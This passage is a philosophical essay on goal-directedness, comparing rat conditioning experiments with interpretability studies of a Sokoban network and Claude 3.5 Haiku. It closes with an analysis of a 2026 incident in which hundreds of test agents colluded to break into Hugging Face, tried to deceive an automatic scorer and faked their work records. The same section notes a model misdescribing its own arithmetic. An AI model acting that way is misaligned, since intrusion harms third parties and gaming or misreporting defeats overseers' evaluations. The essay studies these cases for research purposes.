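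It is harder to say whether a rat that passes the test intends to get food. The rat might not know that pressing produces food. Seeing the lever might make it think of the food, and that thought might trigger the pressing, though less strongly once the food disgusts it. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla made this explanation less likely in 1985 by training rats to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another. When they devalued one of the foods, the rats mainly cut down on the action that had earned it. But the lever and the chain look different, so each might still have reminded the rats of its own food. Later experimenters avoided this problem by using a single pole, which rats pushed left for one food and right for another.

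In 1990, Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson argued that an animal's action is intentional if it depends on a desire for the outcome and a belief that the action will produce it. They argued that rats' lever-pressing can meet both conditions. This is a reasonable use of "intentional", but it demands less than having an intention for reasons, as the man running for a bus does. The devaluation test shows that a represented outcome guides the rat, but not that the rat can consider whether the outcome is worth pursuing.

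An experiment by Bernard Balleine suggests a similar limit. He trained hungry rats to press a lever for food, then tested them when they were no longer hungry. They pressed less only if they had already eaten that food when they weren't hungry. A person who has just had a large meal usually doesn't need to taste a sandwich to know that it isn't worth a long walk. The rats seem to have relied on a remembered value for the food, which didn't change with their hunger until they ate the food again.

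## Explaining goal-directed behaviour in AI systems

The experimenters who made a rat's food disgusting had to infer what was guiding the rat from its lever-pressing. Researchers studying an artificial neural network can record every number inside it, change any of them, and rerun it from the same starting point. They can therefore apply the intervention test inside the system by altering a state that seems to represent an outcome and checking whether the behaviour changes.

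A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from other units by weights set during training, adds up the results, and passes on a number called its activation. A full record of this arithmetic would be a mechanistic explanation even in Malcolm's strict sense, with no mention of goals. But it would be as laborious to use as a description of every current in a chess computer, so researchers look for larger parts, such as patterns of activation that carry recognisable information, and try to find out what each one does. Such a part could represent an outcome, and researchers have to examine a network to find out whether any of its parts does.

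### A plan in a puzzle-playing network

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid. In their version, the player has to get four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong move can make the puzzle unsolvable.

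The network had learned to play by trial and error, with rewards, over 250 million moves. Nobody had given it a model of the game or a procedure for searching ahead. Yet networks of this design, which Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019, solve more puzzles when they have extra time to compute before moving, as a player who plans ahead would. Many learned rules of thumb together might produce the same behaviour, so Bush and colleagues looked for plans inside the network.

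They set three requirements for planning. The system has to form sequences of possible future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. They guessed that the network might store two pieces of information about each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each has five possible values (up, down, left, right and never). Because these values depend on future moves, the researchers had to let the network finish a puzzle before working out the correct values for its earlier moves.

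To find out whether the network contained this information, the researchers trained linear probes. The network has 32 activations for each square in each of its three layers. A probe computes a weighted sum of these 32 activations for each of the five values and predicts the value with the highest sum. A probe with 32 × 5 = 160 weights is too simple to solve Sokoban puzzles itself. Probes given the network's activations nevertheless did far better than probes given only the board. When the researchers drew the predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows mostly joined up into routes from boxes to targets, though some routes had gaps.

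The researchers could also watch the routes form. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. Sometimes the network started with an obvious route that was blocked and replaced it with a longer one, or it switched a box to a different target. When the researchers made the player stand still for five moves, the arrows steadily became better predictions of what it later did. The evidence that the network evaluates its routes is weaker than the evidence that it forms them, because the evidence for evaluation consists of examples in which a route changed for the better.

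A network can contain information that has no effect on its behaviour, so the researchers also altered the plans. They designed puzzles in which the player could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one. Without intervention, the network took the short path. The researchers then took the 32 numbers that a probe used to recognise "never" and added them to the activations for squares on the short path. To the activations for the first square of the long path, they added the numbers for the direction that led along it. In other puzzles, they used the same method to send a box to its target by a longer route. They used 200 puzzles of each type and counted an attempt as a success only if the network solved the puzzle by the longer route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random numbers of similar size.

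| Success rate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirecting the player, numbers from probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Redirecting the player, random numbers | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Redirecting a box, numbers from probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Redirecting a box, random numbers | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The results for random numbers varied a great deal between sets, so disrupting the network in almost any way sometimes sends the player along the long path. But the probes' numbers worked much more often. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the rest of the decoded route also changed to fit the alteration, which suggests that the network had formed a new plan.

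This is good evidence that the network has plans and acts on them, but it is less clear that it represents a goal. The researchers changed the route but not the destination, since an attempt counted only if every box still ended up on a target. This is like telling the woman on the stairs that the lift is working again. To isolate a goal, they would have to find a state that stands for a box being on a target and alter it so that the network built routes to somewhere else.

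The routes that grow backward suggest that the network treats targets as places to end up. But the targets are visible on the board, and the network's weights may just make routes grow from any target there. The network would then represent the way to each target without separately representing its goal, and its preference for targets would lie in its weights, much as *E. coli*'s attraction to aspartate lies in its receptors.

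Bush and colleagues also tested the network during training, after every million moves for the first 50 million. The better their probes could decode its plans, the more additional puzzles it solved when they gave it time to compute. They found some evidence of planning in a network of a different design and in a simplified Pac-Man game, but they leave open whether a general-purpose network could learn to plan in any environment.

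### A rhyme chosen before the line

A language model writes text one word or part of a word at a time, and most of its training consists of predicting the next one. It could therefore write a rhyming couplet by improvising until the last word of the second line, then looking for a word that rhymed and made sense. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic expected to find this when they studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, in 2025. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

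The researchers broke the model's activations down into features, which are patterns that appear when a text involves something recognisable, such as rabbits or a particular sound. They built a simplified replacement for the model out of these features and traced which features activated which others. Since the replacement might not work the way the model does, they checked the results by suppressing or strengthening features in the model itself.

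At the line break before the second line, features for words that rhyme with "it" were already active, and these activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that when the researchers suppressed the rhyming feature, the model ended the line with "jaguar". When they suppressed only "rabbit", the line ended with "habit".

The chosen word also affected the words leading up to it. The "rabbit" features helped produce the word "like", which introduces the comparison. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a lead-in that suited "habit" instead. They then inserted the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and in 70 per cent of cases the model ended its line with the inserted word. After a first line about moonlight, for example, the model would normally have written about a peaceful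 night, but with "green" inserted it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the carrot couplet, the same kind of alteration had an effect only at the line break.

The "rabbit" features seem to be a represented goal in the sense used here, because they stand for an outcome, a line that ends in "rabbit", and guide the choice of words that lead to it. The model also reached the same last word by different means in different poems. Anthropic's researchers call this planning, but Bush and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of possible actions, and the poem study doesn't show that the model had worked out the words in between. It may have had a goal at the line break and worked out those words as it wrote the line.

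The goal is also narrower than making a rhyme. "Green" doesn't rhyme with "light", yet the model still wrote the line toward it. A writer still trying to rhyme would have had a reason to reject the word. The need for a rhyme seems to have its effect when the model picks candidate words, after which the chosen word guides the line. This may be true only when researchers artificially strengthen a word, since a strong enough intervention might override a later check for rhyme.

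Anthropic's researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed some, or the model may not always choose the last word in advance.

A finding from the same research is relevant to whether a language model has reasons. When the researchers asked the model for 36 + 59, it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add the ones, carry the one and add the tens. But in the network, one set of features had estimated the sum roughly, another had computed the last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9, and the two results were combined to give 95.

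The model's account of its arithmetic lacks the authority that Dennett gave to a man's account of why he is making a journey, because the model learned to explain addition from its training texts and learned to do addition separately. The example shows that a model's statements about its aims have to be checked against other evidence. It doesn't show that they are always wrong, since it concerns a method of calculation rather than an aim, and people can also be wrong about how they do mental arithmetic.

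### Measuring goals from outside and inside

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either by observing behaviour or by looking inside a network.

Matt MacDermott and colleagues propose a behavioural measure of goal-directedness, using the example of a mouse in a maze with a piece of cheese. The mouse counts as directed towards the cheese to the extent that one can predict its movements well by assuming it is doing its best to reach the cheese. A mouse that always takes the shortest route therefore scores much higher than one that wanders at random.

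Rajcic and Søgaard consider what happens when the cheese is removed from the maze. Every path is then equally good for reaching cheese, so a mouse that searches carefully does no better than one that wanders. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives both mice a score of zero, on the grounds that a system can't be directed towards something it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that zero is also the highest possible score in this maze, so the measure can't be used to distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that doesn't. They see this as a confusion between having a goal and being able to reach it. For language models, Tom Everitt and colleagues have proposed measuring what a model can do and then how much of that ability it uses on a given task. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this might solve the problem.

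They think it is harder to say exactly what the goal is. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and it might want it now or be content to have it later. A tennis player might want to win, or to win by a certain margin. However precise the description of a goal, we can always add a further condition that fits the behaviour so far. Okasha made a similar point about organisms, and the reply is also similar. An experimenter can replace the cheese with nuts, or delay the meal, and see what the mouse does. No series of experiments will separate every possible description, but a ruler marked in millimetres can't separate every possible length either, and we don't conclude from this that length is subjective.

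Their example of two mice raises a more practical difficulty. Each mouse can smell the cheese and see where the other goes. If one mouse sees its rival turn away from the cheese, it has to decide whether the rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Calculating its best move requires modelling what each mouse thinks about the other, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A measure that compares behaviour with the best possible behaviour may therefore be impossible to compute for AI systems that work with people or with one another. Rajcic and Søgaard rightly add that failing to measure something doesn't show it is absent.

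Rajcic and Søgaard object to internal measures because two systems can have the same goal but implement it in entirely different ways, so a probe that works on one may fail on the other. They also argue that a goal may depend partly on a system's surroundings. For example, a mouse might learn to find cheese while representing it only as something yellow. Some systems may not need to represent a destination at all. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a study by Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues, who found that mice learn to represent their progress through a task and can use that representation for several different outcomes. The Sokoban network might work in a similar way, since nobody has isolated a representation of a destination in it.

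Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks. They then tried to train other programs to identify each network's task from its weights. The programs did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly.

This conclusion goes well beyond the result. The networks only sorted points into two groups, so they didn't choose means to an end, and it is doubtful that they had goals. A network's weights also determine how it sorts any point, so one could probably tell which task it had learned by running it on points from both tasks. The weights contained the information, but the programs failed to extract it, possibly because of the programs' own limitations, as Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge. The programs also had to find something in common among hundreds of separately trained networks, whereas Bush and colleagues'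 probes had to work on only one. The experiment suggests that a universal goal detector may be hard to build, but it doesn't show that researchers can't find a particular goal in a particular network.

Their most general argument, which concerns Dennett, is that if we ascribe goals to a system because this helps us predict it, measures of goal-directedness show only how well the system fits our way of modelling it. Dennett would accept that two interpretations can work equally well, but he also held that the patterns they describe are real. The Sokoban results support him on this. Anyone who added the same numbers to the same activations would see the player take the long path, whatever they thought about goals. Observers have more freedom in whether they call what the researchers altered a goal, a plan or a habit.

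### Beliefs that fit any system

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) contains a mathematical result that might seem to support the sceptics. The paper aims to state precisely what it means to treat a system as if it had beliefs and a goal. In its framework, a system receives an input and produces an output at each step. An observer interprets the system by imagining an environment that it might believe it is in, and an event that would count as success there. The interpretation is permissible if the system's behaviour gives it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once in the imagined environment. That environment doesn't have to resemble the real one, because beliefs can be false.

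By this standard, every system has a permissible interpretation, because one can imagine an environment in which nothing the system does affects its chance of success. In such an environment, as in the maze without cheese, every behaviour is equally good, so even a stone counts as behaving optimally.

For a system that never acts at random, McGregor and colleagues proved a stronger result: there is always an interpretation under which its actual behaviour is the only rational one. The observer only has to imagine an environment in which any departure from that behaviour would make success impossible. The broken calculator that always displays 108 is perfectly rational if the observer interprets it as believing that displaying any other number would be a disaster. The behaviour of a system that acts partly at random can't be the only rational one, because it is a mixture of several deterministic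 strategies, and if the mixture is optimal, so is each strategy.

Every system's behaviour is the best way to achieve some goal, so checking for such a goal can't distinguish agents from other systems. McGregor and colleagues call this a kind of "no-go theorem". They don't conclude that calculators have beliefs. They suspect that an interpretation like the calculator's is rarely if ever useful, but admit that they can't yet use their framework to determine which interpretations are better than others.

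Dennett's account of patterns suggests choosing between interpretations by how short they are and how much they predict. The calculator's supposed belief is no shorter than a list of its outputs, and it predicts nothing that the list doesn't. "The network is trying to get the boxes onto the targets" is a short description that predicts how thousands of new puzzles will end. To get the same predictions from an interpretation like the calculator's, an observer would have to write every move in every puzzle into the network's beliefs. The theorem therefore shows that a consistent interpretation isn't enough to explain behaviour, but it doesn't make all interpretations equally good.

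Their framework also shows how hard it can be to tell a system's beliefs from its goals. Suppose a system has two chances to succeed and needs to succeed only once. Its first attempt has a 90 per cent chance of success. The system then moves to environment X if it succeeded or environment Y if it failed, but it can't tell which one it is in. In X it must do A to succeed again, and in Y it must do B to succeed for the first time.

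- If it does A, its chance of succeeding at least once is 90 per cent, because a second success in X adds nothing.
- If it does B, its chance is 90 + 10 = 100 per cent.

A rational system therefore does B, and acts as if it were certain to be in Y, although it is nine times as likely to be in X. An observer who assumed that it wanted to succeed as often as possible would think it was mistaken about where it was. To infer an AI system's beliefs from its behaviour, one has to assume something about its goals, and vice versa. Evidence from inside the system can help. If a probe decoded "probably X" from this system's activations, that would suggest that its beliefs were accurate and that it cared about succeeding only once.

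### The dispute over mental words

If anyone can attribute some beliefs to anything, researchers need a reason to say that a particular AI system "wants" or "believes" something. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that many have used such words too freely. They compare research into whether AI systems "scheme", or secretly pursue goals that their developers don't share, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. In their view, researchers in both fields attributed human traits to their subjects too readily, relied too heavily on anecdotes, and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing.

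When Herbert Terrace studied video recordings of Nim, a chimpanzee in a signing project he had led, he found that many of Nim's signs followed prompts from the teachers. Nim had seemed to combine signs into sentences, so his teachers naturally described him as asking for things, which made it easy to overlook the possibility that they were prompting him. For AI systems, Summerfield and colleagues want researchers to state clear hypotheses, compare a system's behaviour with suitable controls, and avoid mental terms that the evidence doesn't support. They don't claim that AI systems can't scheme.

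Rajcic and Søgaard add that when biologists interpreted organisms in human terms, they often missed the mechanisms behind the organisms' behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard would rather put AI systems into realistic simulations and observe how persistent their behaviour is and how it changes with circumstances, without assuming that the systems have intentions. This would reveal a good deal, but a simulation can include only some of the situations that a system will meet. Predicting what it will do in the others requires some account of what the system is doing, such as a description of its goals.

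In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers argues that researchers should try to explain AI systems by their propositional attitudes, such as believing that something is so or wanting it to be so, because this is the main way we explain people. He challenges them to build a "thought logger", which would record a system's relevant attitudes over time. Knowing which concepts are active in a network isn't enough for this, because an active "rabbit" feature might mean that the model is reading about a rabbit, expects somebody else to mention one, or is about to mention one itself. These possibilities lead to different behaviour, and we ordinarily distinguish them with words for attitudes.

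In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), Chalmers suggests a more cautious vocabulary. A system has a "quasi-belief" if one can interpret its behaviour as expressing that belief, whether or not it has real beliefs or conscious experience. The term is useful, but we need to restrict which interpretations count. Otherwise, McGregor and colleagues' result implies that the broken calculator has a quasi-belief about the danger of displaying 109.

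The rhyme study meets most of Summerfield and colleagues' demands while using the kind of language that Chalmers defends. The claim that the model is aiming for "rabbit" predicts that suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break will change the earlier words as well as the last one. If the model were improvising, the earlier words would stay the same. The researchers ran this test, and the earlier words changed. But the result doesn't justify every mental term. Saying that the model wanted a rhyme might suggest that it would be disappointed with "jaguar", or that it could consider whether rhyming was worth the trouble. The experiment provides no evidence for or against either claim. The mechanistic explanation of the couplet requires a represented goal, but not an intention of the kind a man has when he runs for a bus.

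### The motive for an attack

Mental terms are harder to avoid when no one can yet trace a system's behaviour through its activations. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing thousands of AI agents (models that can use software and act on their own) on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. About 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a Redwood researcher and two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to establish what the agents were trying to achieve.

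To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent must obtain a secret string of characters, the flag, by exploiting a particular weakness in a program. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it, rather than looking for solutions to the tasks.

One source of evidence was the agents' chains of thought, the notes that a model writes for itself as it works. The investigators used AI agents of their own to classify the notes of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

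- 97 showed interest in the scorer or its code.
- 89 wanted a solution, or records of other agents' attempts.
- 66 wanted infrastructure or passwords that the group could share.
- 44 were exploring in case something useful turned up.
- 21 wanted to help other agents.

The main motive for around 60 per cent of them was to find out about the scorer, and for roughly 30 per cent it was to find solutions or records.

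These figures are tentative because the investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully. They warn that the two main motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want other agents' records for what they revealed about the scorer. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, did the classifying, and the investigators found that it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose notes it was reading. Anthropic's arithmetic example is another reason to be cautious about what models write about themselves, though notes a model writes before acting can influence its actions, unlike an explanation it gives afterwards.

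The agents' behaviour is better evidence. Within hours of finding a way to communicate, they worked out how to generate the flag for any task. According to Redwood Research, they could have earned full marks just by submitting it. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also read the record of their work and fail them for obtaining the flag in the wrong way. Although OpenAI's scorer did not read the record, the agents put great effort into faking or editing it, and set traps to find out which commands the scorer ran. One agent that coordinated much of this work hoped that Hugging Face's computers might be connected to the ExploitGym programs, and it seemed to lose interest in the attack when other agents found no connection.

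The general decline of the attack is weaker evidence. Activity fell after the search found nothing useful about the scorer, as one would expect if the motive was to learn about it. But many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at about the same time, probably because an outside process shut them down.

One possible explanation that doesn't refer to beliefs or goals is that training had given the agents a habit of joining in with whatever other agents were doing. Some evidence supports this. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack soon took part, and many took on a role with little deliberation. One researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. Such a habit could explain why so many agents joined an attack that was already under way.

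It doesn't explain why the group chose this project. A rival explanation that doesn't appeal to intentions would also have to account for why agents that could generate the right flag kept working, why they tampered with records that nobody was going to score, and why one of their coordinators turned away from Hugging Face when it found no link to the test. These actions have almost nothing in common as sequences of commands, but they fit together if the agents were trying to pass and believed that the scorer would read their records. Bennett required explanations by goals to unify behaviour in this way.

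The belief is especially hard to leave out of the explanation because it was false. A scorer that read the agents' records did not exist, so it can't have caused anything they did. Something in the agents must have carried the misinformation that there was one. The rival explanation could be that words from the ExploitGym paper changed the words and commands that the agents produced later. That is presumably true, but predicting which commands would follow would require considering the information about the scorer in those words and what the agents needed from the scorer. The rival explanation would then differ from the explanation by motive mainly in its vocabulary.

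An experiment could test whether agents attacked Hugging Face to deceive the scorer or out of a habit of following the group. If researchers convinced some agents that the scorer checked only the flag, those trying to deceive it should submit their flags and leave Hugging Face alone, while those merely following the group should still join the attack. The investigators couldn't run this experiment because they had no access to the model that made up about 95 per cent of the agents involved. Their evidence supports the motive of deception better as an explanation of what the group was doing than of why any particular agent joined in.
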